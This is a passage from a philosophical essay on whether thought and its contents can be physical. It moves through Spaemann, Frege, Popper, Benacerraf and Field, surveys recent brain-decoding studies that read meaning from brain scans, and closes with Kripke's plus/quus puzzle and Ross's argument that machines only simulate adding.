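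Spaemann also says that living things decide what will affect them. When we walk from a bright room into a dark one, we see nothing at first, but the eye adapts, and a minute later it responds to a faint light that had no effect on it before. A food bowl makes a hungry dog come running but hardly affects a dog that has just eaten. The first example is weak, since a camera with automatic exposure also adapts to the dark. Spaemann would presumably answer that nothing is at stake for the camera. If so, his argument depends on living things having something at stake, not on their ability to adapt.

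Ramelow reports that Spaemann ascribed tendencies even to atoms and molecules, because he thought we could not otherwise pick out which events are the effects of a given cause. This complicates his view, since if atoms already tend toward something, it is less clear why a thermostat made of them does not. The best reply is probably that the metal strip in a thermostat tends to expand when heated because it is metal, but nothing in the metal tends toward a room at twenty degrees.

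Even if all of this is right, it doesn't yet explain what was wrong with Kempe's proof. A hungry animal's search ends when it eats, and its satisfaction is a fair sign that it has found what it was after. Kempe was also satisfied at the end of his search, but his proof was invalid. Spaemann was aware of this difference, and distinguished the soul, which belongs to everything alive, from *Geist* (spirit or intellect), which he did not think we could understand as a means of self-preservation. For him, a being with *Geist* knows that it is not the centre of the world. Language also requires speakers to look beyond their own point of view. Spaemann observes that someone who says "I am in pain" has to hold back the scream, anticipate how the listener will understand the words, and follow rules that already existed.

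On Spaemann's account, life explains why there is someone who can fail, while the shared world of signs determines what counts as failing at a proof. This distinction is sensible, but it means that striving is not enough for thought, and Spaemann needs a separate argument that striving is necessary.

### Survival and truth

Many biologists would explain our ability to reason as a product of natural selection. Spaemann objects that selection favors survival, not truth. In the Munich lecture, he asks how we could know that our knowledge is a set of strategies for coping with the environment, if that is all it is. Ramelow draws the more general conclusion that a theory of evolution that treats reason this way cannot account for its own claim to be true.

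The argument resembles Husserl's charge that psychologism undermines itself, and it works against the same kind of opponent, since anyone who says that knowledge is *nothing but* adaptation has trouble explaining why we should believe that claim. But a biologist can say that our abilities evolved and are often accurate because inaccuracy is dangerous. A monkey that misjudges the distance to a branch falls. This explanation is weaker for subjects more remote from survival. Being right about map colouring, for example, probably didn't help any of our ancestors have more children. In such cases we have to rely on methods that people developed much later, such as writing arguments down so that others can check them for mistakes, as Heawood did with Kempe's proof. Spaemann is therefore right that selection doesn't guarantee truth, but it doesn't follow that creatures produced by selection cannot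 find it.

Spaemann concluded that we can understand the capacity for truth only as creation. He did not reject evolution, since he thought God could work through chance as well as natural laws. He also admitted that he could not first establish that reason is reliable and then use it to prove that God exists. He thought the reliability of reason was in doubt after Nietzsche, and that people could believe in both reason and God or in neither. This admission is unusually candid for a defender of theism, but it will not persuade someone who trusts reason and sees no need to believe in God.

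Another of Spaemann's arguments starts from grammar. An audience gathered to hear him speak on 6 December 2004, so it will always be true that it gathered on that date. He concludes that every truth is eternal. But memories and traces fade, and one day no people will be left to remember anything. Spaemann asks what kind of reality the truth about that evening will have then, and answers that there must be an absolute consciousness that preserves everything that has happened.

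In *Seelen*, Spaemann cites Husserl for the view that the truths of logic and mathematics do not depend on anything mental. Yet his argument from grammar works only if a truth has to be present to some mind, and Husserl attacked Sigwart for believing something similar. Spaemann could make his two statements consistent by saying that truths depend on God's mind and not on human psychology. But a reader persuaded by Husserl has no reason to accept that a truth must be present to any mind, since whether the audience gathered that evening will not change when everyone has forgotten it.

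### Frege's third realm and Popper's World 3

Frege held that truths do not depend on any mind. In his essay "The Thought" (1918) he asks whether the thought that the Pythagorean theorem expresses could be an idea in somebody's consciousness. Ideas belong to the person who has them, so nobody else can have my headache or my impression of green. If thoughts were like that, we would have to speak of my Pythagorean theorem and your Pythagorean theorem, and we could never disagree about whether it is true. But thoughts are not things in the outer world either, since nobody can see or touch them. Frege concluded that we must recognise a "third realm", whose members are imperceptible, like ideas, but need no owner. The theorem was true before anyone discovered it, just as a planet acted on other planets before anyone saw it.

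Frege said that we grasp thoughts rather than produce them. Thoughts can affect the world only when someone grasps them, takes them to be true and acts accordingly. In a manuscript that he did not publish, he called this grasping perhaps the most mysterious process of all.

The Austrian-British philosopher Karl Popper proposed a livelier version in the 1960s. His World 1 contains physical things, World 2 contains states of consciousness, and World 3 contains the contents of thought, including theories, problems and arguments. To show that World 3 is more than a reflection of World 2, he imagined two disasters. In the first, people lose all their machines and everything they have learned about using them, but libraries survive, along with the ability to learn from books. Civilisation could recover after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and recovery would take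 thousands of years.

The example shows how much depends on recorded knowledge, but a critic could say that only ink and paper survive the first disaster. Popper's example from arithmetic is better. He thought that people invented the sequence of natural numbers, and that prime numbers came with it as an unintended consequence. Nobody decided that there would be infinitely many primes, and mathematicians had to find this out.

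Unlike Frege's realm, Popper's World 3 has a history. Kempe's proof entered it in 1879, and the proof was flawed from that day, before anyone noticed. This account suits proofs, sonatas and scientific theories, which do seem to have beginnings. It is less convincing for simple truths, because six pebbles would divide evenly into two groups of three whether or not anyone had invented the number six. Popper agreed with Frege that contents affect the physical world only through minds, as when engineers understand a theory and use it to build something.

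### From contents to thinkers

If Frege is right and the theorem has no location, it may seem that whatever grasps the theorem cannot be physical either. Spaemann was drawn to this conclusion. *Seelen* includes an argument for the immortality of the soul that he says has never met a really strong counter-argument. The argument is that reason, in dealing with truths that do not come into being or pass away, leaves the sphere of perishable things so clearly that it is hard to see why it should remain wholly tied to that sphere. He says only that this "suggests the thought" that the mind belongs to eternity, and he adds that a soul without a body would be something shadowy, because thinking gets its objects through the senses.

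A fairly strong counter-argument is that thinking about something does not generally require resembling it. A historian can think about the Bronze Age without being three thousand years old. Physical things can also be related to abstract ones. A five-kilogram brick is related to the number five, which has no weight, and nobody concludes from this that part of the brick is immaterial. Brain events might likewise have contents that are not physical.

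A person grasps the number five and the brick does not, so the comparison shows only that the nature of the content leaves open whether grasping is physical. Anyone who wants to argue that the thinker is immaterial has to find something in the thinking itself that no physical process could have, as Ross later tried to do.

Hutter's essay shows that someone can believe in non-physical contents without positing such a thinker. It first appeared in 2006, in the same collection as the original version of Spaemann's. Hutter follows Frege in holding that thoughts are distinctive because they can be true, and that they belong neither to the physical world nor to anybody's inner life. But he says explicitly that he does not mean to add a third substance to Descartes's two. He thinks recognising thoughts as a separate class of phenomena helps us understand a person as a unity of body and mind. Whether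 or not it does, his view of thoughts does not commit him to a soul that could exist without a brain.

### The same argument applied to a machine

If a computer takes Kempe's place, the same five steps lead to the conclusion that the proof is not any event in the computer. The voltage changes in its circuits are neither valid nor invalid, and each happens in only one machine, though many machines can run through the same proof.

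The argument about proofs does not separate people from machines. If it shows that the computer cannot understand the proof, it also shows that Kempe's brain could not, because it makes the same claims about neurons as about voltages. A dualist can accept this and say that Kempe understood things with something other than his brain. The difference between Kempe and the computer would then lie in this additional thing, and the argument does not show who or what has it. If instead a brain can grasp a proof that is not located in it, then the proof's absence from a computer does not prevent the computer from grasping it.

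Spaemann did not use it for that purpose. In *Seelen*, he gives a different reason why a computer does not think: thinking is only thinking if the thinker experiences it as thinking. Its achievements have to be expressions of a life. He points out that a person is dead when she stops breathing, not when she stops thinking. A thinker must also already have a world and find herself in some mood in it. Without this there is only a simulation of thought, and only living beings can recognise it as a simulation.

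Spaemann's objection also involves selfhood, which Ramelow explains through Spaemann's account of remembering pain. Yesterday's toothache does not hurt today, and I may even be glad when I think about it, but I still remember it as mine and as something I felt from the inside. A thermostat does not connect its past and present states in this way, and perhaps an animal doesn't either.

This position has the advantage that no new achievement by a machine can undermine it. Spaemann thought it a weak defence of the mind to look for tasks that a computer could never perform, since the defenders would have to keep finding new tasks as computers mastered the old ones. He expected computers to surpass the world chess champion permanently, which they have, and he did not think that this had anything to do with whether computers think.

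The disadvantage is that Spaemann's position depends entirely on the link between thought, experience and life, and he says more about how we recognise that link than about why it must hold. He argues that we understand a dog's hunger by analogy with our own, and that we know what life is only because we are alive. Both claims may be true, but they concern how we know about other minds, and it does not follow that only living things can have minds. A computer shares much less of our biology than a dog does, so the analogy gives us much less reason to attribute experience to it. This is a good reason to doubt that machines have experience, but it does not justify as much certainty as Spaemann expresses.

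### How anyone grasps a number

Husserl's appeal to insight left open how anyone comes to know something that has no place and causes nothing. The American philosopher Paul Benacerraf gave this problem its best-known form in "Mathematical Truth" (1973). He compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

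A sentence saying that there are certain cities seems to have the same form as one saying that there are certain perfect numbers. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 equals 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. If the first sentence is true because those cities exist, the second should be true because those numbers exist. We know about cities because they affect us, through the light they reflect or the reports of people who have been there. But numbers do not affect anything, so the most natural account of what makes mathematics true seems to leave us unable to know any of it.

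Benacerraf assumed that knowing something requires a causal connection with it, and many philosophers have since given up that assumption. Hartry Field, another American philosopher, restated the problem in the 1980s without it. When mathematicians believe something about numbers, they are usually right. What goes on in their heads therefore shows a striking correlation with facts about objects they have no contact with, and this correlation needs an explanation.

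Believing in immaterial souls does not help explain how a person grasps a theorem. If someone learned the Pythagorean theorem at the age of twelve, her soul would have changed then, and the theorem could no more cause a change in a soul than in a brain. Frege had no explanation of grasping, and Popper only moved the difficulty to World 2. Spaemann could answer that God, to whom every truth is present, made minds capable of truth. That would explain why the correlation exists, but not what happens in a person who grasps a theorem.

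The calculating machine suggests part of a more modest answer. Its wheels match arithmetic because an engineer made them do so, and numbers don't have to act on them. People who learn to count have no engineer, but they have pebbles and fingers, teachers who correct them, and later other people who check their proofs. A process like this can make someone's habits match arithmetic without any contact with numbers themselves. This explanation works well for small sums, but it is less satisfying for theorems about infinite sets, because nobody has ever handled an infinite set.

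Nominalists avoid the problem by denying that abstract objects exist. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Field tried to show that physics does not need them by restating Newton's theory of gravitation without mentioning numbers. He argued that mathematics is useful because it shortens inferences from one physical claim to another, and that it can do this without being true. He later said that "2 + 2 = 4" is true only in the sense that "Oliver Twist lived in London" is true, as part of a well-known story. A nominalist can also explain why two mathematicians agree on a proof by saying that they are disposed to write and say similar things, without assuming a shared content that both grasp.

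If nominalism is correct, Spaemann's intentional contents are not in the brain simply because they do not exist. The access problem disappears too, since there is nothing to access. But Field still needs the notion of one claim following from others, which he treats as basic, and a nominalist has to be able to say that Kempe's conclusion did not follow from his steps. It did not follow even in 1879, when every mathematician who had read the proof was disposed to accept it. Denying that contents exist therefore does not remove the standard of correctness, and a nominalist who wants a wholly physical account of thinking still has to explain how a brain or a computer can be subject to it.

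## Reading meaning from brain scans

Spaemann wrote in 2010 that intentional contents have no counterpart in the brain. Neuroscientists have since built decoders, programs that turn recordings of brain activity into text about what a person is hearing, watching or silently saying. Some of that text is a fair paraphrase, so something in the recordings seems to correspond to what the person had in mind, but it is less clear that anyone has found the content itself.

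### A decoder for stories

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and two colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin described the best-known decoder in *Nature Neuroscience*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow to small blocks of brain tissue. Three people each listened to sixteen hours of podcasts and radio stories over fifteen sessions. Blood flow changes slowly, so one image reflects up to about twenty words, according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*.

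The program compares guesses with the scan because such images are too blurred for anyone to read a sentence from them directly. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. GPT-1, a language model from 2018, turns each stretch of a story into a list of numbers that reflects the words and their context. A statistical procedure then learns, separately for each person, to predict the scan from those numbers. When the person hears a new story, GPT-1 generates likely next words for several draft passages. The program predicts the scan that each draft would have produced, keeps the drafts whose predictions best match the real scan, and moves on to the next words.

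NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) gives an example in which a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The wrong pronoun is typical, and the decoder could not recover names of people or places at all. At 72 to 82 percent of time points, its text was closer to the original than chance would predict, but a passage can meet that standard without being a good paraphrase. UT Austin's own announcement, *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds*, reports that the text closely matched the original's meaning about half the time. Roughly a quarter of the decoder's words also occurred in the story, according to the word-overlap score that Suvakovic and colleagues list for the original study.

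The participants also imagined telling short stories, and the researchers could tell from the decoder's output which of five stories each person had imagined. When the participants watched silent films, the decoder described some of the events, although the researchers had trained it only on speech. Huth thought the team was decoding "something that is deeper than language". Another possible explanation is that people narrate silent films to themselves.

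The decoder produced unintelligible text for people it had not been trained on. It also failed when participants resisted by naming animals or telling themselves a different story while the recording played. The same sounds still reached their ears, so the decoder had been relying on what people did with the sounds and not just on hearing. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* reports, however, that researchers have since transferred such decoders from one person to another by matching their responses to the same silent films.

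### Other languages, films and inner speech

If a decoder picks up meaning and not just sounds or grammar, it should work to some extent across languages. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, with scans from 227 people who heard or read Chinese, English or French. For 112 of them, the text was *The Little Prince*. Among selected sentences, pairs that evoked very different brain responses in one language also tended to do so in the others. In all six combinations, decoders trained on one language produced better text in another than the decoders' language model did without brain data.

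Chinese and French listeners hear very different sounds in a different order, so the similarity probably comes from meaning. But some of it is coarse, because the shared structure included how concrete, social and emotionally arousing a sentence was, and many sentences with different meanings match on all three.

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) tested whether brain scans could reveal how things relate to each other as well as which things are present. Six people watched short videos and later recalled them. A decoder translated their scans into numerical features of the kind a language model computes from captions, and a second language model altered a draft description, word by word, until its features matched the decoded ones. The resulting descriptions identified the right video out of a hundred about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. Horikawa then shuffled the words in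 the descriptions. A decoder that detected only birds, snakes and eating would do equally well with "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird", but shuffling made the descriptions significantly worse at telling the right video from the wrong ones. The method also worked without data from the brain's main language areas, which is evidence against the idea that it depends on people silently narrating the videos.

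Decoders trained on brain responses to pictures also work on responses to language, and vice versa, but according to *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* they always do worse on the kind of material they were not trained on. So what they detect is only partly shared between seeing and reading.

The best word-for-word results come from activities closer to movement. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of nine people, made for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The recordings used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The decoded text averaged 39 wrong, missing or added words for every hundred typed, and for the best participant half the sentences had at most one error. But typing involves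 commands to the fingers, and a decoder that recovers keystrokes recovers spelling, which leaves the meaning for an English reader to supply.

Inner speech is closer to what people ordinarily call thinking. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, using electrodes implanted in four people with severe speech impairments. When two of them silently said assigned sentences, a decoder chose among 125,000 words with an error rate of 26 to 54 percent. In another task, participants counted coloured shapes without being told to use words, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. But when the researchers asked them to think of something like a favourite film quotation, most of the output was gibberish.

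Fluent or accurate output does not by itself show that a program has used brain data. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) described a word decoder tested on 723 people. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) ran the same kind of decoder on artificial signals that contained no brain data. It scored 22.0 percent, against 22.3 percent on real recordings. The decoder received overlapping stretches of signal, and the overlaps revealed how long each word had lasted, which helps a great deal in telling "the" from a longer word. When the decoder processed each word separately, it scored 9.5 percent on real recordings and 5.8 percent on artificial ones. The brain data therefore contributed to the results, but much less than the 22.3 percent score suggested. Suvakovic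 and colleagues found a similar problem with their own decoder, which chose the right next word from a hundred about 43 percent of the time whether or not they replaced the scan with zeros.

Failing to find meaning in a brain scan is also weak evidence that it is absent. In *Differential weighting of information during aloud and silent reading*, researchers scanned people reading single words and detected information about the words' appearance, spelling and sound, but none about their meaning, which the readers presumably knew.

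### Mathematicians in the scanner

Spaemann's example was a proof, and proofs are harder to study than stories. Amalric and Dehaene ran the closest experiment for *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (2016). They scanned fifteen professional mathematicians and fifteen other academics, who heard statements such as "a finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant" and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. The mathematicians judged 63 percent of the mathematical statements correctly. The other academics judged 37 percent correctly, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

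In the mathematicians, all four branches of mathematics tested activated much the same areas at the front, top and lower sides of the brain. These areas hardly overlapped with those for understanding sentences or for general knowledge, but they overlapped with areas active when people do sums or look at numerals. Meaningful mathematical statements produced stronger and longer activity than nonsense made from similar words.

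In *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) later found a similar network in blind mathematicians, so this network does not depend on having seen diagrams. Researchers still dispute how much the areas for general meaning contribute to mathematical thinking. *Math on cortex*, a study of experts following long demonstrations, suggests the answer may depend on how complex the task is and on whether researchers record brain activity while people listen or while they reflect afterwards.

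Spaemann could accept all of this. He allowed that researchers might find the state of concentrating on a mathematical problem, and these studies find roughly that. They show that a mathematician is thinking about mathematics and making sense of it, but not which theorem she has in mind.

The main comparisons were between mathematics and general knowledge, and between meaningful and meaningless statements, not between true and false ones. Even if a scan could separate the statements people judged true from those they judged false, it would reveal only their opinions, and these mathematicians were wrong more than a third of the time. Kempe's 1879 proof contained a mistake, and a perfect decoder applied to him that year would have reproduced it.

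### Thermometers and ciphers

Researchers train a decoder on brain recordings paired with labels for what the person was hearing, seeing or writing. These labels come, directly or indirectly, from people who already understand the material. Tang's team used the words of the stories, Zhang and colleagues used the typed sentences, and Horikawa used captions that he paid members of the public to write. Horikawa's participants were Japanese, but the decoded descriptions were in English because the captions were in English, not because the participants were thinking in English.

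This explains why spontaneous thought is so hard to decode. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) points out that nobody can collect recordings paired with a person's spontaneous inner monologue, and that researchers who ask someone to think a particular sentence cannot check whether the person did. She used silent reading instead, where the text is known. Typing has a similar drawback, since the people Meta's system is meant to help cannot type (The Next Web, *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required*, 2026).

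A decoder can succeed on new stories only if brain activity already varies in a regular way with what people understand. Labels let researchers use that regularity, but they cannot create it. Similarly, people calibrate a thermometer by marking the mercury's level at known temperatures, such as those of melting ice and boiling water, but the mercury rose and fell with the temperature before anyone marked the tube. The need for labels therefore does not show, as a critic might conclude, that the meaning comes from them and was never in the brain.

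The comparison with a thermometer is less helpful to anyone who wants to say that brain activity is about something, because a mercury column, like smoke, cannot be mistaken. If the sun is shining on the bulb, only the person who takes the reading for the air temperature is mistaken. Similarly, a reliable link between brain activity and stories does not explain how people can misunderstand a story.

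A page of cipher does have a message, and had it before anyone broke the code. Codebreakers do not always need labelled examples either. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, in 1952 without any bilingual text, by working from patterns in the signs and guesses about place names. Something like this might one day work for brains. If the distances between brain responses mirror the differences in meaning between sentences, a program could try to match the two without knowing which response went with which sentence. (Guo and colleagues matched the sentences in advance, so they have not shown this.)

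A cipher has a message because somebody wrote it for a reader, but nobody wrote the patterns in a brain. If those patterns have content, they must get it in some other way. Lipski (2016) argues in *Intentionality and Neuroscience* that every kind of representation needs a function that connects inner states to the surroundings. He also expects that some translations between mental and neural descriptions will hold only for one person and for a limited time, which fits how researchers calibrate decoders.

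### Correlate or content

Many neuroscientists would say that patterns of activity across the brain represent contents and help cause thinking. Decoding alone does not establish that the patterns have this causal role. A mechanic could estimate an engine's speed from its heat, even though the heat does not turn the wheels. Horikawa's test without the language areas has the same limitation, because leaving a region's data out of the analysis does not change the activity in the participant's brain.

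Stimulation and injury provide better evidence. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they passed small currents through groups of brain cells that respond mainly to one direction of motion, the monkeys reported that direction more often. Amalric and Dehaene cite patients who have lost most of their language through brain injury but can still understand numbers and even manipulate algebraic expressions. These findings show that particular brain activity matters for particular kinds of thought. However, they concern directions of motion and broad abilities, and nobody has made a person believe a theorem by stimulating her brain.

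The English philosopher Roger Scruton made the critic's case in the New Atlantis essay *My Brain and I*. When a computer displays a picture of a woman, an engineer can explain every pixel without mentioning her. The picture also shows viewers how she looks, but that is information in a different sense, and only a person can see her in the picture. Scruton says a centre in the brain does not interpret signals either, because interpreting is something people do.

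Dennett answers that we can usefully describe even a thermostat as responding to information and making mistakes, without imagining a little person inside. Scruton replies that we can also explain a thermostat without describing it this way. If we could explain the brain that way too, he says, we would be describing something necessary to a person's thinking, but not her thought.

I think Scruton's picture example proves less than he wants it to. If the picture is a photograph, the engineer can leave the woman out only because the explanation starts with the file, which contains those values because she stood in front of a camera. A description of the brain alone might leave out what a thought is about for the same reason, and the missing part could still be physical.

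Experiments could show whether a brain pattern is only a correlate of a thought or its vehicle, which carries the content as ink carries a recipe. Suppose researchers could recreate in Anna the pattern that normally accompanies her judgment that there is no largest prime. If she then made that judgment, drew conclusions from it and defended it against Carla, the pattern would be functioning as a vehicle. Misunderstandings offer an easier test. When a speaker uses "bank" to mean a place to keep money and a listener takes it to mean the side of a river, researchers could check which meaning the listener's brain activity fits. Decoders trained on the words of a story treat such cases as noise.

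None of this would show that the vehicle is the content, or that a brain's state determines what its owner is thinking about. When the drinks machine went to Panama, its states changed their meaning while its workings stayed the same. If brains are like that machine, two people could have identical scans and different thoughts. Because the scans would be the same either way, someone who denies this needs an argument about what gives a state its content.

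## An adding machine: Kripke's puzzle and Ross's argument

If two people can have identical brain scans and different thoughts, something besides the scanned state must determine what each is thinking. The American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what that could be, using addition as his example because nobody disputes the right answers. His book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though he thought Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version. Ten years later, James Ross used the same example to argue that human thinking is not wholly physical and that no machine has ever added two numbers.

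### Plus and quus

Suppose Anna has never done a sum involving a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He does not dispute the arithmetic. His suggestion is that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke called "quus":

- If x and y are both below 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

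So 52 quus 3 is 55 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as in addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum Anna has ever done fits both functions.

Having done more sums would not help her. For any finite list of sums, we can choose a number N larger than every number added in it, and define a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below N and gives 5 otherwise. This function matches every sum on the list, but it isn't addition. The 5 could be any other number, so infinitely many functions fit any record a person could leave. Kripke's explanation, quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, is that "in the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

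The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Anna should make it false, and she may cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. That fact must also explain why she ought to answer 125, not just why she did.

She might say that she learned a rule: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles, and then gives 5. A mathematician's definition looks more secure:

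- x + 0 = x.
- x + (the number after y) = the number after (x + y).

Quus violates the second line, since 56 quus 56 is 112 and the number after that is 113, but 56 quus 57 is 5. So nobody who accepts this definition for every number can mean quus. But Anna has also used the words "every" and "the number after" only finitely many times, so the sceptic can ask what she meant by those, and then ask the same about any rule she gives for interpreting them.

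The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* counts at least ten kinds of fact that Kripke's sceptic rejects. In the solution Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein, no fact about Anna makes it true that she means addition, but people may say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough.

Calculators raise the same problem. If one displayed 5 for 68 + 57, we would say it had malfunctioned, but that is true only if its job is to add. A physical examination can show what the machine does but not what its job is. Husserl's mechanic faced the same problem when the worn tooth made the wheels stop at 11.

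### Ross's argument

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, thought Kripke had stopped too soon. If physical facts cannot settle whether someone is adding, and people do add, then adding must involve more than physical facts. The American philosopher Edward Feser has defended this argument in several places, and Feser (2013), in *Can machines beg the question?*, spells it out in roughly these steps:

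1. Some thinking, such as adding or reasoning by a valid rule, has one exact form and no form incompatible with it.
2. No physical process has one exact form in this sense.
3. So such thinking is not a wholly physical process.
4. Machines are wholly physical.
5. So machines do not think in this way, and a calculator only simulates adding.
6. People do think in this way.
7. So people are not wholly physical.

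Formal determinacy means having one exact form rather than any of its rivals. It is unrelated to determinism, the view that earlier events fix later ones.

Ross defends the first step with an example from logic. Someone reasons that if it has rained, the street is wet, and it has rained, so the street is wet. This rule of inference, *modus ponens*, never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the premises are about. Ross points out that this is a feature of the single inference. If what the person did were no more a case of this rule than of some unreliable one, her reasoning would not be valid. Likewise, when Anna adds 11 and 11, she is doing something that, done without mistakes, would have given 44 for 22 and 22. For Ross, the function is this way of getting from questions to answers, and the list of questions and answers is only "the logical tail of the comet".

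Ross adapts quus for the second step. Kripke's version is weak as an argument about machines, because anybody can type 68 + 57 into a calculator and see that it doesn't display 5. Ross therefore moves the point where quus diverges from addition beyond the machine's lifetime. In one of his examples, the answer is x + y if y is less than 10^40 years and x + y + 1 otherwise, so the first answer that differs from addition would come after the conjectured end of the universe. No answer the machine ever gives could then show which function it computes.

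He says the late divergence is only an illustration, and that each operation is already indeterminate. A machine that was quadding when it displayed 4 for 2 and 2 would have produced a "quum" that happened to equal the sum. Even an infinite series of answers would not settle which function the machine was computing, because two functions can agree on all the even numbers and differ on the odd ones, or differ only in cases that never arise.

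Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function the machine computes. Ross goes further and says that the machine definitely does not add, since adding would exclude every rival function and the machine excludes none. It adds "the way puppets walk". A later book chapter by Ross, also called *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, applies this to the chess matches of 1996 and 1997 between Garry Kasparov and an IBM computer. Ross says that only Kasparov was playing chess. He also extends the argument from form to content. One device can sound an alarm when there is smoke and another when something moves, but neither judges that there is smoke in the room. (He makes a similar point about musical performances, whose sounds fit more than one score.)

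Ross concludes that such thinking is not *wholly* physical. He allows that it may need a physical medium, as speech needs sound, so brain scans and the effects of brain injury are not objections to his argument.

### People who only simulate

The most obvious objection to Ross is that people don't really add either. Perhaps nobody's thinking is a perfect case of addition, just as no door is a perfect rectangle.

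Ross calls this reply "expensive" because it would mean that nobody has ever done any logic or pure mathematics. He also argues that it defeats itself. To deny that I add, I have to know what I am denying, so I must have addition in mind rather than some rival function, and my denial is then itself a thought about one exact function. The same applies to doubt, because someone who wonders whether she is adding or only simulating addition must understand the difference. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, adds that if nobody ever reasons validly, nobody has a valid argument for the view that thought is indeterminate.

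The self-defeat argument is a good reply to anyone who says that people cannot tell addition from quus. Kripke had to tell them apart to explain the puzzle, and his readers had to do so to follow it. However, a materialist can agree that people mean addition and say that physical facts make this so. The self-defeat argument does not refute that position, so Ross needs the claim that no physical process has one exact form.

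### What Anna would have said

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, before anyone asked Anna for 68 + 57, it was already true that she would have answered 125. Perhaps her meaning addition by "+" consists in such dispositions, which are physical facts about her brain and body.

Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Anna always says that 6 + 5 is 10, 6 + 6 is 11 and 6 + 7 is 12. If she means by "+" whatever function her answers follow, she means some strange function and has made no mistakes.

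In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman replies that this refutes only a crude version of the view. He thinks a word's meaning depends on all of a person's dispositions together. Someone who calls a raccoon in the dark a cat is mistaken because he would call it a raccoon in better light, and because he believes that cats don't turn into raccoons when the light improves. Similarly, Anna's answer of 10 conflicts with what she would say if she counted the marbles. To show that her answer of 125 is a mistake, a sceptic would have to find more deeply entrenched habits that favour 5, and there aren't any.

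This rules out quus as Kripke defined it, but not every variant. Some numbers are so long that Anna would die before she finished reading them. Kripke's sceptic describes "skaddition", which agrees with addition for all numbers that people can add and gives 5 for the rest. Anna's dispositions fit both addition and skaddition. Kripke argues that we can't appeal to the answers she would give if she had a bigger brain and a longer life, because nobody knows what such a creature would do, and it might go mad. If we stipulate that she would carry out her intention to add, we assume what we wanted to explain. Jackman grants that this objection raises a real issue, but he doubts that it leads to scepticism about meaning.

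The objection is weaker if we look at how Anna gets her answers. To add 68 and 57 on paper, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. At each column she has two digits and either a carried 1 or nothing, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Applied one column after another, these cases determine the sum of any two whole numbers, however long. Someone who skadded in this way would need an extra step to detect large numbers and switch to 5. A mechanic could look for the corresponding part in a calculator and find that it isn't there. Ross insists that a function is more than a list of answers, but a physical process is more than a list too. He moves too quickly from the claim that the list leaves open which function is being computed to the claim that the process does.

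But the mechanism does not settle whether the machine is adding or computing some other function. When an adding machine with eight wheels adds 1 to 99,999,999, it displays eight zeros, because there is no ninth wheel to take the last carry. Taken literally, it computes a function that starts again from zero at 100,000,000. People prefer to say that it adds and has run out of wheels, because that description is more useful to them.

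### More and less natural functions

Another American philosopher, Nelson Goodman, invented the word "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things afterwards. All the emeralds found before that date are both green and grue. Most people think green is a real similarity between things and grue is a trick.

David Lewis, also an American philosopher, held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that this helps to determine what people mean. On his view, a word means whatever best combines naturalness with fit to how the word is used. In 1983 he applied this to Kripke's puzzle, arguing that someone who quadds has to do something different when the numbers get big, whereas someone who adds goes on in the same way. Nothing about Anna amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so on this account she means addition.

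Kripke had already rejected an appeal to simplicity, arguing that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what Anna means but cannot create a fact for the hypotheses to be about. This does not answer Lewis, for whom naturalness is part of what makes it a fact that she means addition, not just evidence that she does.

Ross could object that Lewis has added something to the physical facts, since no physical measurement shows addition to be more natural than skaddition. But physics needs some distinction of this kind. Every observation so far fits both the law that falling bodies near the ground accelerate at a constant rate and a law on which they do so only until next Tuesday. Ross accepts that a falling body satisfies some rival function just as well as the usual one. Most physicists would find this hard to believe, for reasons that have nothing to do with minds.

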